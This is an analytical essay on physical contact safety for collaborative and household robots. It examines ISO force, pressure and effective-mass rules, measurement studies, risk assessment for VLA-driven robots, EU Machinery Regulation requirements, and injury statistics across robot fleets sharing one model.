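The main objection to the rule is that a robot arm isn't equally heavy in every direction. If someone pushes sideways against the tip of a nearly outstretched arm, the joints turn and the tip yields fairly easily. If they push along the arm towards its base, the joints can hardly turn, and the tip feels almost immovable. The standard calculation for a direction *u* is

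1/m_u = uᵀ · J(q) · M(q)⁻¹ · J(q)ᵀ · u

where *q* stands for the joint angles, *M(q)* (now a matrix) describes how the arm's mass resists turning at each joint, and *J(q)* converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. All of this changes with the arm's posture. For one posture of a Franka Emika arm, Kirschner and colleagues calculated 2.9 kilograms, compared with 5.5 by ISO's rule. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the rule usually makes robots slower than they need to be, but that in some postures it underestimates the mass and permits too much speed.

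Kirschner and colleagues found that replacing ISO's rough mass with a more accurate calculated one made the estimate of force much worse. They drove the Franka arm into a measuring device that represented a clamped hand, at speeds that should have produced 280 newtons. With ISO's mass, the formula gave a speed limit of 0.40 metres per second, and the device recorded up to 289 newtons. With the calculated mass, the limit rose to 0.55 metres per second, and the device recorded up to 413 newtons.

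Svarny and colleagues help to explain why. They measured 2,250 collisions by two cobots and one ordinary industrial arm, and used the momentum of each impact to calculate the mass that would have produced it. For the UR10e at low speeds, this mass was as high as 60 kilograms, although the calculated effective mass was 12.5 kilograms. The formula models the robot as a block sliding freely into the person, but a real robot's motors keep pushing until the controller registers the collision. When the researchers put a touch-sensitive skin on the UR10e and connected it to the emergency stop, the peak force in clamped collisions fell by 56% on average, compared with 10% when the skin triggered a gentler kind of stop.

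The formula can also overestimate the force. When Kirschner and colleagues had the device represent a person's back, the same method predicted 420 newtons for a clamped contact, but the four robots produced 147 to 311. Svarny and colleagues found settings in which a robot could move at up to four times the prescribed speed and stay under the limit. So the formula isn't reliably cautious, and an engineer can't correct it with a fixed safety margin.

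### Clamped hands

Zanella and colleagues also criticise how ISO treats clamping. The specification lowers the force limit for a body part that the robot might trap, but still uses the effective mass of a part that can recoil. This makes little difference for the chest. With the 140-newton limit, the 15-kilogram robot could move at 0.27 metres per second by ISO's method and 0.23 if the chest is modelled as immovable.

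People put their hands near a robot's gripper more often than any other part of the body. A hand's effective mass is only 0.6 kilograms, so by ISO's method the same robot could approach it at 0.67 metres per second. If the hand is lying on a table, the right figure is 0.13, one fifth of that. *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration* (Byner, Clever and colleagues, 2022), whose authors work for the robot maker ABB, proposes an extension of ISO's model to cover such cases.

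Unclear definitions make the problem worse. Kirschner and colleagues report that a UR10e may move at 1.25 metres per second if an engineer classes a short blow to a clamped hand as transient and uses every value in ISO's table, but at only 0.28 metres per second if the engineer treats the hand as immovable. (Their stated inputs give about 1.35 and 0.31, a similar gap.) They didn't test the higher speed because they expected the force to exceed the 500 newtons their device could take.

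### Contact area

The worked example used only the force limit, but when something narrow hits the body, the pressure limit becomes the stricter one. Suppose the 15-kilogram arm is holding a box, and a corner with an area of 0.2 square centimetres hits the breastbone. ISO's pressure limit there is 120 N/cm², or 240 N/cm² for a brief impact. The brief-impact limit permits 48 newtons on the corner. With the same chest stiffness, the speed limit drops from 0.54 to 0.09 metres per second.

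Sources disagree about whether the force limit rises when the contact is broad. Zanella and colleagues write that ISO's force limits assume a contact area of at most one square centimetre and are calculated by multiplying the pressure limits by that area. An engineer who knows that the real area is two square centimetres could then double the force and the speed. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, likewise describe the pressure limits as the basis for estimating forces. Behrens and Pliske treat the force limit as a separate maximum that applies however broad the contact is.

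The figures in ISO's table favour Behrens and Pliske's account, in which the force limits came from older literature on injury. If the force limits had been calculated from the pressure limits using a single contact area, dividing each force limit by its pressure limit would give the same area every time. It gives 1.0 square centimetre on the forehead, but 0.6 on the jaw, 0.5 on the fingertip and 1.3 on the shoulder joint. The disagreement matters in practice because, on Zanella and colleagues' reading, an arm with a two-square-centimetre contact surface would be allowed to hit a chest at 1.07 metres per second, with a force of 560 newtons. Padding a robot makes it safer, but the evidence doesn't support raising the force limit in proportion to the contact area.

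### Measuring a contact

Predictions can be off by more than 100 newtons, so engineers have to measure. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (ISO/PAS 5672, 2023) describes how. The engineer puts a measuring device where the body part would be and drives the robot into it.

The device that Svarny and colleagues used has a spring and a rubbery pad that together imitate the back of a hand. It takes 1,000 force readings a second, with an error of at most 3 newtons. Imitating other parts of the body requires different springs and pads, and Fraunhofer IFF (2021) used its volunteers' responses to estimate the right stiffness for future devices. Measuring pressure requires a separate sensor on the contact surface.

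For a crushing contact, the engineer fixes the measuring device in place. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (peak pressure)* (2021), a protocol from a European project on robot safety, warns that the recording may have both a transient and a quasi-static phase. For a free impact, the engineer either puts the device on a movable mount or keeps it fixed and converts the reading. The example in COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object (peak pressure)* is a worker who reaches in to straighten a slipped component and gets hit on the outstretched arm. The mount is hard to get right. Svarny and colleagues' moving rig weighed 5.3 kilograms, almost nine times ISO's figure for a hand, so it would have recoiled less than a real hand.

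Repeated measurements also vary a good deal. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports 60 impacts at 0.4 metres per second that averaged 98 newtons, against a limit of 140, with a standard deviation of 44. If the readings follow a bell curve, about one in six was over the limit. The researchers had also put foam on the measuring device, and they estimate that the forces would have been 20% higher without it, which would raise the share to about one in three. Some of the variation arises because the device gives different readings when the robot hits it off-centre, but some depends on exactly when the robot received the command to stop, and a person would feel that difference.

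Engineers test the whole application instead of the bare arm. The Danish Technological Institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* describes tests of the robot together with its tool and workpiece. RIA (2018), an American trade body, had already warned in its testing guide that a force-limited robot isn't safe "out of the box". In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots makes the same point by asking whether a weak robot would be acceptable if it handled a knife.

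Kirschner and colleagues needed about 50 minutes to find a compliant speed for one contact point and one body part. Three points and two body parts would take more than five hours, and the engineer has to repeat the work whenever the robot's work cell changes. The researchers conclude that this makes flexible workspaces uneconomical.

ISO/PAS 5672 covers professional use in industry and services. It excludes consumer robots, although it states that its methods may suit them. It doesn't cover friction, shearing or falls, or how to identify which contacts need testing.

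### When the numbers keep changing

The second premise holds well enough on a production line, where the arm carries the same part along the same path past a worker who stands in the same place. An engineer can use the formula to choose a starting speed, then measure the force and adjust the speed. The result stays valid until the job changes.

A general-purpose robot switches tasks every few minutes. When the 15-kilogram arm from the example picks up a five-kilogram bag of shopping, its effective mass rises to 20 kilograms and its speed limit at the chest falls from 0.54 to 0.48 metres per second. If it then puts down the bag and picks up the box, the limit is 0.09 metres per second with a corner in front and 0.54 with a flat side in front. The shape and orientation of what the robot holds can therefore matter much more than the weight. A camera may show both, but nobody has taken measurements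 with that object held in that grip.

A robot that leans, turns at the waist or steps forward adds to the problem by putting more of its mass behind its hand. ISO's half-mass rule would give a 60-kilogram humanoid an effective mass of 30 kilograms, but this is only a guess because the specification covers industrial arms. The formula predicts that if this robot walked into someone's chest at one metre per second, a slow walking pace, the force would be about 655 newtons, more than twice the limit.

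On the person's side of the formula, the force limit, stiffness and effective mass also vary with the part of the body that is hit, and the effective mass depends on what is behind it too. Someone leaning on the fridge can be clamped because they can't recoil as they could in the middle of the kitchen. For a 5.5-kilogram Franka arm, Zanella and colleagues calculate an average limit of 1.69 metres per second if the arm can only hit a forearm that is free to move and the controller works out the arm's effective mass in each posture. With the rough mass rule and the possibility of clamping, the limit falls to a fifth of that. If the robot can't detect which part of the body it might hit, it has to use the limit for the face, which is 0.10 metres per second.

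The 30-kilogram robot would be far slower. ISO gives the face a force limit of 65 newtons and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. If the head can't move back, these values limit the robot to about 0.04 metres per second, so it would need a minute and a half to cross a four-metre kitchen.

A manufacturer can also avoid the calculation by building a robot too weak to need it. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 puts such robots in Class I. Ferraro and colleagues list the conditions, which the hardware must meet without help from safety functions: a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a speed of at most 0.25 metres per second and a force of at most 50 newtons. As they write, 50 newtons is below ISO's pain limits for every part of the body, though most of the Mainz volunteers felt pain at the jaw at well under that force. Ferraro and colleagues also expect most mobile robots to fall outside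 the class, because the base counts as moving mass. The bag of shopping weighs about 50 newtons, so a Class I robot would struggle to lift it.

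## Foreseeable contact when the task is not fixed in advance

Each measurement of force or pressure covers a single contact that an engineer has already identified. The third premise is that engineers can identify all the contacts that matter before anyone uses the robot. In a factory they mostly can, because the job is fixed in advance. A household robot that takes spoken instructions has no fixed job, so its maker can't know what it will be holding when it bumps into someone.

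### How assessors list contacts

For example, a cobot might place metal housings on a fixture while a worker beside it feeds in screws. The assessor starts with one robot, one gripper, one kind of housing and one bench layout, and works out where a person could be at each step of the robot's cycle. The gripper could come down on a hand resting on the fixture. The arm's elbow could swing into the worker's upper arm. The worker could bend down for a dropped screw and straighten up with their head in the arm's path.

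The worker could also reach in to straighten a crooked housing without stopping the robot. This belongs on the list as foreseeable misuse. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers misuse that the integrator, the company that sets up the robot for a particular job, can reasonably foresee.

For each contact, the assessor notes the body region, whether the robot could trap it, and which surface would hit it. An engineer then measures the force and pressure. If a reading is over the limit, the engineer can slow the arm on that part of its path or change the design, for example by rounding off the gripper or putting a guard over the pinch point. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to first eliminate or minimise hazards through design, then add protective measures, and finally warn users about the remaining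 risks. If the firm later switches to a heavier housing or moves the bench, the assessor has to review the list of contacts again.

No such list is strictly complete. ISO states that it can't name every significant hazard, because the sources of hazard are often unique to each application. But the list can be good enough for one fixed job, because the program determines where the arm will be, even if the worker does something unexpected.

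### Why the application is collaborative and the robot is not

The 2025 standard describes only applications as collaborative and doesn't use the term "collaborative robot". ISO counts the robot, its gripper, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery as parts of the application. Zanella and colleagues connect the change to a common belief that collaborative robots are safe by design, which leads companies to neglect other protective measures.

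Roberta Nelson Shea made this case in 2016 when she asked about a weak robot that handles a knife. According to Control Design, she answered that this is not an acceptable collaborative application and that the robot needs proper guarding. Such a robot might pass every force test in ISO's annex with an empty gripper, but it would still be dangerous with the knife. ISO gives the examples of a hot metal bolt, a small but harmful payload, and a box of paper tissues, a large but harmless one, and a certificate for the bare arm wouldn't cover the difference between them.

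If the workpieces and the task program help define the application, then on a literal reading a robot run by a vision-language-action (VLA) model starts a new application whenever someone gives it a new instruction. ISO's method would require another assessment between "clear the table" and "now cut the cake". In a factory, an integrator would do this assessment, but a home has no integrator, and the nearest equivalent is the person who gave the robot its latest instruction.

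### Clearing a table while someone leans across it

Suppose a household robot has the 15-kilogram arm from the earlier speed calculations. Its owner says "clear the table" while a guest is leaning across the table to reach the salt. The guest has one hand flat on the table, their belly against its edge and their face not far above the plates.

An assessor who had never seen this robot at work could still list many contacts. The gripper could trap the guest's supporting hand against the table, so the speed formula allows only 0.13 metres per second there. The arm could hit the guest's face, where the limit is 0.06 metres per second if the head can't move back, or the chest, where it is 0.54 metres per second if the guest is free to recoil. The arm could also press on the guest's back and push their belly into the table, and the robot's base could roll onto a foot. The assessor could also predict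 a few contacts from how people behave, since the guest may grab back an unfinished plate and a child may try to hand the robot a glass.

All of these follow from the shapes of the robot, the table and the human body. Other contacts depend on what the network selects:

- The robot may start with the plates or with the steak knife, and it may carry the knife point first.
- It may reach over the guest's arm, reach under it, or wait.
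- If it fails to grasp a glass, it may try again just as the guest draws back.
- It may push a stack of plates across the table instead of lifting it, and pin the guest's wrist against the fruit bowl.
- It may treat the phone under the guest's hand as something to clear away.

Each of these is easy to foresee once someone has thought of it, but they combine, and the permitted speed depends on the combination. Ten kinds of object, each held in three ways, could make 150 different contacts with five regions of the body. Measuring them all would take 125 hours at the 50 minutes that Kirschner and colleagues needed for each, and the results would cover only one table.

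So the third premise is partly true of a household robot. Before the robot is sold, an assessor can list the regions of the human body and the robot's own surfaces, but not every object the robot may pick up or every route it may take while holding one. Regulators could try four substitutes for the missing part of the list.

### One worst-case limit for every contact

The simplest substitute is to assume the worst case every time. Engineers take the body region with the strictest limit, assume that it can't recoil, and cap the robot's speed accordingly. This method needs no list or camera, and the cap is the same in every home.

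Allowing for contact with the face limits this arm to 0.06 metres per second. If the table holds eight items and the arm travels two metres for each, the travel alone takes over four minutes, compared with half a minute at the speed allowed for the chest. A lighter arm would help, because cutting the arm's effective mass to a quarter doubles its permitted speed when the body part cannot recoil.

But the cap covers only blunt contact, and the robot must also clear forks from the table. Under ISO's jaw limit of 110 N/cm², a single tine with a tip of one square millimetre may press with at most 1.1 newtons. ISO's formula then limits the robot to about one millimetre per second, so clearing the table would take more than four hours. The formula is a crude model of a fork hitting a cheek, but a better one would hardly make the limit practical. A worst-case limit is therefore workable for blunt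 contact, provided another rule controls what the robot may hold near people.

### Approval for named classes of task and place

A regulator could approve a robot for a class of tasks in a certain kind of place, much as a driving licence covers cars but not lorries. One class might be clearing blunt tableware weighing under a kilogram from a dining table. Testers would look for the worst cases in the class, such as the heaviest plate, the narrowest rim and a hand flat on the table. If the robot stays under the limits in those cases, it should stay under them in milder ones too. This could reduce the 150 measurements to perhaps a dozen.

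Within its class, the robot can move as fast as the worst case allows, which is still slow if a face may be in reach. It also does less of what its owner asks. For example, it leaves the knives on the table when asked to clear it.

The loss of certainty is more serious, because the approval holds only while the robot recognises what falls outside its approved class. If a napkin covers most of a paring knife, the robot may mistake the knife for a spoon. The safety case then depends partly on correct classification by the same network whose choices the class was meant to restrict.

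A regulator would do better to define classes by measurable properties, such as weight, sharpness and temperature, than by names like "tidying" or "kitchen work". ISO points out that applications of the same kind can carry different levels of risk.

A manufacturer also could not solve the problem by excluding knives in the manual. People will still tell a robot to clear a table that has knives on it, and the European Union requires manufacturers to account for such foreseeable misuse.

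### Limits chosen from what the robot sees

The third substitute is to choose the limit while the robot is moving. Cameras identify which parts of the body are within reach and what the robot is holding, and the controller looks up the permitted speed. The arm could move at 0.54 metres per second near the guest's chest and slow to 0.06 near the face. The gain can reach about 17-fold for the Franka arm that Zanella and colleagues studied.

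A live limit is useful only because it lets the robot move faster than the worst case allows, but it is less certain, and the errors that matter are the ones that let the robot move too fast. At the table, the robot's own arm may block its view of the guest's hand. The guest may lean in just after the controller has selected the limit for the chest. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to react, a head moving at half a metre per second will have travelled 15 centimetres by the time it does. The system also has to judge whether a body part is trapped, and a camera behind the guest can't see whether their belly is touching the table.

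Factory standards give an idea of the reliability required. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 requires performance level d by default for the function that holds a robot to a reduced speed, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a face comes within reach once an hour, a vision system that misses one face in 10,000 fails 100 times as often as that rating allows.

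A less ambitious version looks easier to defend. The robot would only have to detect whether anyone is within reach, and would move quickly if nobody is and at the worst-case speed otherwise. It could also wait a few seconds until the guest sits down. This approach borrows from speed and separation monitoring, and would prevent the robot from working fast right beside people. That is a small loss for most chores, but not for a robot that helps someone cook or get dressed.

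### Statistical testing over sampled tasks

Testers could also measure how the robot behaves instead of trying to list every contact. They would draw up a range of tables, objects, instructions and postures, choose combinations at random, and run the robot around dummies fitted with force sensors. This would estimate how often the robot exceeds a limit, with a margin of error that depends on the number of trials. Such tests can reveal contacts nobody had thought of, like the wrist pinned against the fruit bowl. They also let the manufacturer choose any speed at which the robot passes.

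The estimate holds only for the mix of situations in the sample. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that Erikk Cass, of the data company iMerit, considers a home with children, pets, clutter and changing light nothing like a controlled factory. On this view, a polished demonstration gives no information about the rare, messy situations that determine whether a robot is safe. The point is sound, although iMerit has a commercial interest in persuading robot makers that they need more data.

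When the task is not fixed in advance, random sampling can require many trials to test rare but dangerous combinations. Suppose a guest leans across the table in one trial out of 50, and the robot picks up a sharp knife in one out of 20. If the two are independent, only one trial in 1,000 includes both. Testers can include dangerous combinations more often and correct for it afterwards, but they first have to know which combinations are dangerous, so they still need to list some of the hazards in advance.

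These substitutes probably work best in combination. A regulator could impose the worst-case limit for blunt contact whenever someone is within reach, let the robot handle sharp, hot or heavy objects only when nobody is, and use sampled tests to find out how often it breaks either rule. The robot would be slow around people and would sometimes fail at its tasks, but its safety wouldn't depend on anyone having foreseen the particular situation.

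### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation addresses part of this problem through its rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, though some articles give 14 January, the date before a correction to the text (IBF Solutions).

The date did not change, despite some lobbying. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four manufacturers' associations asked to delay the AI provisions by at least 24 months, arguing that the meaning of the provisions was still unsettled. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay, and the associations dropped the request in early 2026 without giving a reason.

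The European Union requires manufacturers of self-evolving machines to include in the risk assessment any hazards they can foresee, at the time of sale, from the way the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. The control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". The machine must be correctable at all times so that it stays safe. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and those records must be kept for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why.

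The phrase "defined task" matters most for a general-purpose robot, but the Regulation doesn't specify how narrow the definition must be. If a manufacturer may define the task as "household chores", the rule excludes almost nothing. If the definition has to be as narrow as "clearing blunt tableware", the rule amounts to approval by class of task, and the robot is no longer general-purpose.

It doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour" either, according to the certification company Intertek (2025), which warns that the term covers far more than many technologists would assume. A VLA whose parameters stay fixed after sale doesn't evolve in the ordinary sense, though one that receives a new version every few months arguably does.

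Outside assessment is compulsory only if self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. A vision-language-action (VLA) model that moves an arm above a conventional safety layer would probably not need it. A self-evolving vision system that selects speed limits would, so a manufacturer that chose to set limits live in this way would have to meet a regulatory requirement as well as solve the technical problem.

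The table-clearing robot may be exempt from all of these requirements. The European Union excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under its rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. The exclusion clearly covers a robot vacuum cleaner, but it is less clear whether a humanoid that does housework counts as a household appliance.

Detailed standards are also missing. The 2025 editions of ISO 10218 became harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions, so manufacturers who follow them are presumed to meet the legal requirements the standards cover. But the standards have this status under the old Machinery Directive, which the Regulation replaces in January, and they cover only industrial robots. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the new law. Under a July reform, the European Union's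 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Does a model update trigger reassessment?

By ISO's reasoning, changing the robot's model should prompt a new review of foreseeable contacts. A new model can change every path the robot takes, and on a production line, the assessor has to review the list of contacts again when a path changes.

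European Union law sets a higher threshold. A change to a machine already on the market counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either added guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, including a new conformity assessment.

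A scheduled model update doesn't meet the definition, because the manufacturer planned it. In principle, the original risk assessment already covers it as part of the machine's intended evolution. In practice, a company can assess in January how fast and how hard the safety layer will let the robot move under any network, but not how a network that it will train in June will move the robot.

The same definition covers changes made by other people. A cleaning company that retrains its robots on its own footage could legally become their manufacturer, but only if the new behaviour requires new guards or similar measures. A private owner who installs a downloaded model for personal use never becomes the manufacturer, even if the result is dangerous.

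It would be better to ask whether the update undermines the evidence that the robot is safe than whether someone planned the update. The answer depends on which of the four substitutes the evidence comes from.

| Substitute | Speed of the 15 kg arm near the guest | Evidence that a new movement model undermines |
|---|---|---|
| One worst-case limit, blunt contact only | 0.06 m/s | None, if a separate safety layer enforces the limit |
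| Approval by class | As fast as the worst case in the class allows | Tests of whether the robot recognises the limits of its class |
| Limits chosen live | 0.06 to 0.54 m/s, depending on the body region | None, if the vision system is separate and unchanged |
| Sampled tests | Any speed at which the robot passes | All the results |

A manufacturer that relies on sampled tests and updates its model every month would have to repeat the tests after each update or keep selling the robot based on results from an earlier model.

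## How often a tolerable contact may happen

The fourth premise of the argument is that the total is tolerable if each contact is. This is in doubt even for one person, because a household robot could keep every contact under its limit and still nudge someone forty times while helping them cook dinner. It is in doubt for a different reason when a company has ten thousand robots in people's homes, because somebody can still be hurt every ten days even if the chance of injury is too small for any household to notice.

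### No cap on the number of contacts

ISO's limits for collaborative applications apply to one contact at a time. In the procedure that Kirschner and colleagues set out, an engineer classifies each contact separately as safe or not safe, without considering how many contacts occur. The force limit for a robot pressing on a forearm is 160 newtons, whether this happens once a year or once a minute.

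This gap is old. In a 2016 slide presentation, *Collaborative Robot Technical Specification ISO/TS 15066 Update*, Nelson Shea asked at what point repeated contact that at first causes no pain or injury becomes painful and unacceptable. She left the answer to the risk assessment, which has to consider how often contact happens and how long it lasts. She said the designer should make contact "infrequent and avoidable", but gave no number. Her slides also reproduce an American risk table that has only two levels of exposure, low and high, and never rates a minor injury as more than a low risk. An assessor who uses that table would probably treat a hundred knocks a day the same as a thousand.

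This vagueness matters little on a production line, because the engineer who lays out the bench also determines how often the arm and the worker cross paths. It matters more for a robot run by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, because nobody determines how often that robot and people cross paths.

The pain experiments do not help much either. The bruises in the Mainz study suggest that repetition may matter, but each point was pressed only three times, so the results poorly predict the effect of hundreds of presses.

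### A draft that counts contacts

One ISO draft does link the permitted force to frequency. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), numbered ISO/DTR 21260, covers the moving parts of machines in general and has five groups of contact:

- Group 1 is for impacts below the pain limit. They may reach 44 newtons and happen any number of times.
- Group 2 is for impacts above the pain limit. They may reach 120 newtons, but only if they can happen to the same person at most once a day.
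- Group 3 is for sustained contact below the pain limit, up to 22 newtons, again at any frequency.
- Group 4 is for stronger sustained contact, up to 43 newtons, at most once a day to the same person.
- Group 5 is for sliding contact, as when an arm brushes past someone.

For sliding contact, ISO limits the sideways pull on skin to 5 newtons per square centimetre for a single rub. The limit drops to 2.5 if the rubbing goes on for more than half an hour, at up to one rub a second. This is the only limit in the draft that falls gradually as contacts add up.

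The draft covers only adults. It excludes contact above the shoulders, which designers must prevent, as well as sharp edges, hot surfaces, and anything that follows the first contact, such as a fall. ISO accepts that the permitted contacts will give some people minor injuries such as bruises.

The draft standard accepts bruises, but it is stricter than the collaborative limits, which are based on the onset of pain. The table compares the two for the chest, and applies the speed formula to the same 15-kilogram arm and a person who is free to recoil.

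| Rule | Sustained contact (N) | Impact (N) | Permitted frequency | Speed of the arm (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative limits, chest | 140 | 280 | No cap | 0.54 |
| Draft, below the pain limit | 22 | 44 | No cap | 0.08 |
| Draft, higher loads | 43 | 120 | Once a day per person | 0.23 |

So the draft would let a machine hit someone's chest once a day with less than half the force that a collaborative robot may use all day long. This is partly because the draft has one set of limits for the whole body below the neck, so they have to be low enough for its most sensitive parts. The force limits are also based on a small contact area. Each is almost exactly the matching pressure limit multiplied by 0.8 square centimetres, the smallest area the draft allows.

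The draft's figures also fit the newer pain data better. In the Fraunhofer tests, impacts on the breastbone began to hurt at 110 newtons, which is between the draft's two impact limits.

### Why the draft is stuck

Voting on the draft closed on 18 September 2025. According to Certifico's *ISO/TR 21260* (2025), a notice on an Italian safety-information site, the draft was under publication a day later. ISO referred it back to the committee on 6 October and still listed it at that stage in June 2026.

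ISO's public listings give no reason for the decision. One plausible reason is duplication, since DIN says the robotics committee's new document on biomechanical thresholds covers contact with "robots or moving machine parts", which is nearly the same subject. But the robotics project was already under way when voting on the machinery draft opened, so duplication alone doesn't explain why the draft got as far as it did. The robotics document, which may be the replacement, will take a while, since ISO had it at an early drafting stage in June 2026.

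This is also the second time that work on the subject has run into trouble. ISO (2018) drafted a full standard under the same number, but the standards bodies abandoned it after circulating it for comment. The 2025 version was a technical report, which informs engineers but does not bind them. So no published ISO document currently sets a numerical limit on how often a robot may bump into someone.

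### No injuries, or an occasional bruise

Nelson Shea presents the collaborative approach as a scale that runs from the first sensation of touch, through pain, to irreversible injury. Collaborative operation is allowed up to the onset of pain, and even a minor injury is not allowed. German insurers had earlier been less strict. Zanella and colleagues describe the insurers' first recommendations as criteria for forces with a low risk of minor injury, which is close to the machinery draft's position.

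The best argument for allowing no injury at all is that if a contact below the limit has exactly zero chance of injuring anyone, a million such contacts also have zero chance, and nobody needs to count them. The fourth premise would then be true, at least for injury.

But the chance isn't zero, as the Mainz bruises showed. Pain also adds up even when injuries don't. Most people would put up with one twinge from a kitchen robot but would return it if it caused forty in an evening.

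The argument for accepting an occasional bruise starts from that small remaining chance. Zanella and colleagues ask whether a system with a small probability of causing harm can count as safe. By ISO/IEC's definition of safety, it can. People already accept occasional bruises from furniture, dogs and each other. A standard that allows for them can set a strict limit for frequent contacts and a looser one for rare ones. The arm in the table may move almost three times as fast if it rarely touches anyone.

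But a limit of once a month would be easier to defend than the draft's limit of once a day. A bruise takes a week or two to fade, and the draft allows another impact on the same spot the next day. Over a year, one person could receive 365 impacts of a kind that ISO expects to bruise some people.

The higher limits would also be hard to use for a household robot. An engineer can show that a machine with a fixed cycle will touch the same person no more than once a day, but nobody can show this for a robot that decides its own movements. Its maker would have to stay within 44 newtons for impacts and 22 for sustained contact, unless the robot could keep count of its contacts. To do that, it would need to recognise each person it touched and remember how hard the contact was. Ten robots in a care home would also have to share their counts, or one resident could get ten painful knocks in a day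 without any robot breaking the rule.

Despite these problems, the draft's structure suits household robots better than a single limit for every contact, because the permitted force depends on how often people experience the contact.

### Ten thousand robots for a year

Suppose a company has 10,000 robots in homes and each one touches somebody once a day. That is a modest assumption. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes. Only one of those mistakes would have to cause a contact.

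The fleet makes 3.65 million contacts a year. Suppose one contact in 100,000 injures someone. The expected number of injuries is then

3,650,000 / 100,000 = 36.5,

or about 37 a year. If the fleet instead matched the one-in-750 bruising rate from Mainz, it would cause nearly 4,900 bruises. That comparison is rough, because the Mainz volunteers were all pressed until it hurt and most household contacts would be gentler.

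An individual owner would see almost none of this. At one contact a day and one injury per 100,000 contacts, a household would have an injury once every 274 years on average, so its robot and its neighbours' robots would seem perfectly safe.

The total number of injuries grows with the fleet even if each robot's injury rate stays the same. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that manufacturers will ship about 82,000 humanoids in 2026. They won't all work in homes, but if they did, the same assumptions would give about 300 injuries a year.

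There is a good case that the larger total doesn't make the risk less tolerable. Each household faces a chance of about 1 in 274 per year and gets a robot that does the housework. It is no worse off when another household buys one. On this view, regulators should judge robots by the risk to each person, much as they might judge cars by injuries per kilometre driven, and the fourth premise holds for ten thousand robots as well as for one.

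That seems right but incomplete. It addresses the objection about adding up small risks across many people, but not the one about forty nudges to the same person. It also assumes that somebody knows the injury rate and that it stays constant.

### How many contacts it takes to show that injuries are rare

If each contact has a probability *p* of causing an injury, and contacts are independent of each other, the chance of getting through *n* contacts without one is

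(1 − p)ⁿ.

To bound the rate with 95% confidence, testers need a run so long that it would stay free of injuries at most one time in twenty if the true rate were *p* or worse. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For a rate of 1 in 100,000, *n* is about 300,000 contacts without an injury. If one injury occurs, the testers need about 474,000 contacts in total, with no second injury.

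A hundred trial homes with one contact a day each would take more than eight years to produce 300,000 contacts. A laboratory rig that made one contact a minute around the clock would take about seven months. The full fleet would need only 30 days, but the company would already have sold the robots and would be testing them on its customers.

The company would need far longer to show that it meets a stricter target of fewer than one injury a year across the fleet. It would need about 11 million contacts without an injury, which would take the whole fleet three years on an unchanged model.

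Testers can shorten the work by counting overloads, meaning contacts above the force limit, instead of injuries. They have to do this on a rig anyway, since a dummy doesn't bruise. If one overload in 100 injures someone and contacts below the limit never do, testers only need to show that fewer than one contact in 1,000 is an overload. That takes about 3,000 contacts, or 50 hours on the rig. The saving is large, but it depends on the one-in-100 figure, which would have to come from injury data that hardly exist. It also depends on contacts below the limit being harmless, which is doubtful for ISO's present values.

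### One model in every robot

The calculations so far treat each contact as independent of the others. This is reasonable for mechanical faults such as worn joints, which develop in different robots at different times, but much less so for robots that run the same VLA. Their networks share the same weights, or internal parameters, so if one robot misjudges a situation, the others will tend to misjudge it too.

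An update can introduce a fault into the whole fleet overnight. A fault can also go unnoticed until conditions change in many homes at once. For example, a network trained mostly on people in long sleeves might misjudge where a bare forearm is. Robots using it might work well all winter and then strike arms across the country on the first hot weekend. A test of 300,000 contacts in January would have missed the fault because none of them involved a bare forearm.

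Shared faults can concentrate injuries in time without changing the average injury rate. Two fleets could each average 36.5 injuries a year. In the first, injuries are independent, so the yearly count usually falls between 25 and 49. In the second, nobody is injured for nine years. In the tenth, a bad update causes an injury in one of every 1,000 contacts, or ten a day, and the company takes 36.5 days to fix it, by which time 365 people have been hurt. A limit on the average rate per contact would not distinguish the two fleets, and the second would look far safer during its first nine years.

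A cap on each robot works no better. If a regulator allowed every robot one painful contact a day, a bad update could cause all 10,000 robots to reach that limit on the same day, hurting 10,000 people without any robot exceeding its cap.

Shared weights can also concentrate harm on one person. If the network misjudges how far a wheelchair user's elbow sticks out, it will probably do so every time the robot passes them in the hallway. A human helper would learn after the first bump, but a robot with fixed weights won't unless its maker has given it some form of memory or sends it a corrected model.

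Because the robots share a model, one corrected version can also fix them all quickly. The number of people hurt therefore depends largely on how soon the company notices a fault. It could release each update to 100 robots first. In 30 days, they would make 3,000 contacts, which would give a 95% chance of revealing a fault that injures someone in one contact out of 1,000. If the company withdrew the update at the first injury, one person would be hurt instead of hundreds. But the trial would almost certainly not reveal a fault that injures someone in one contact out of 100,000.

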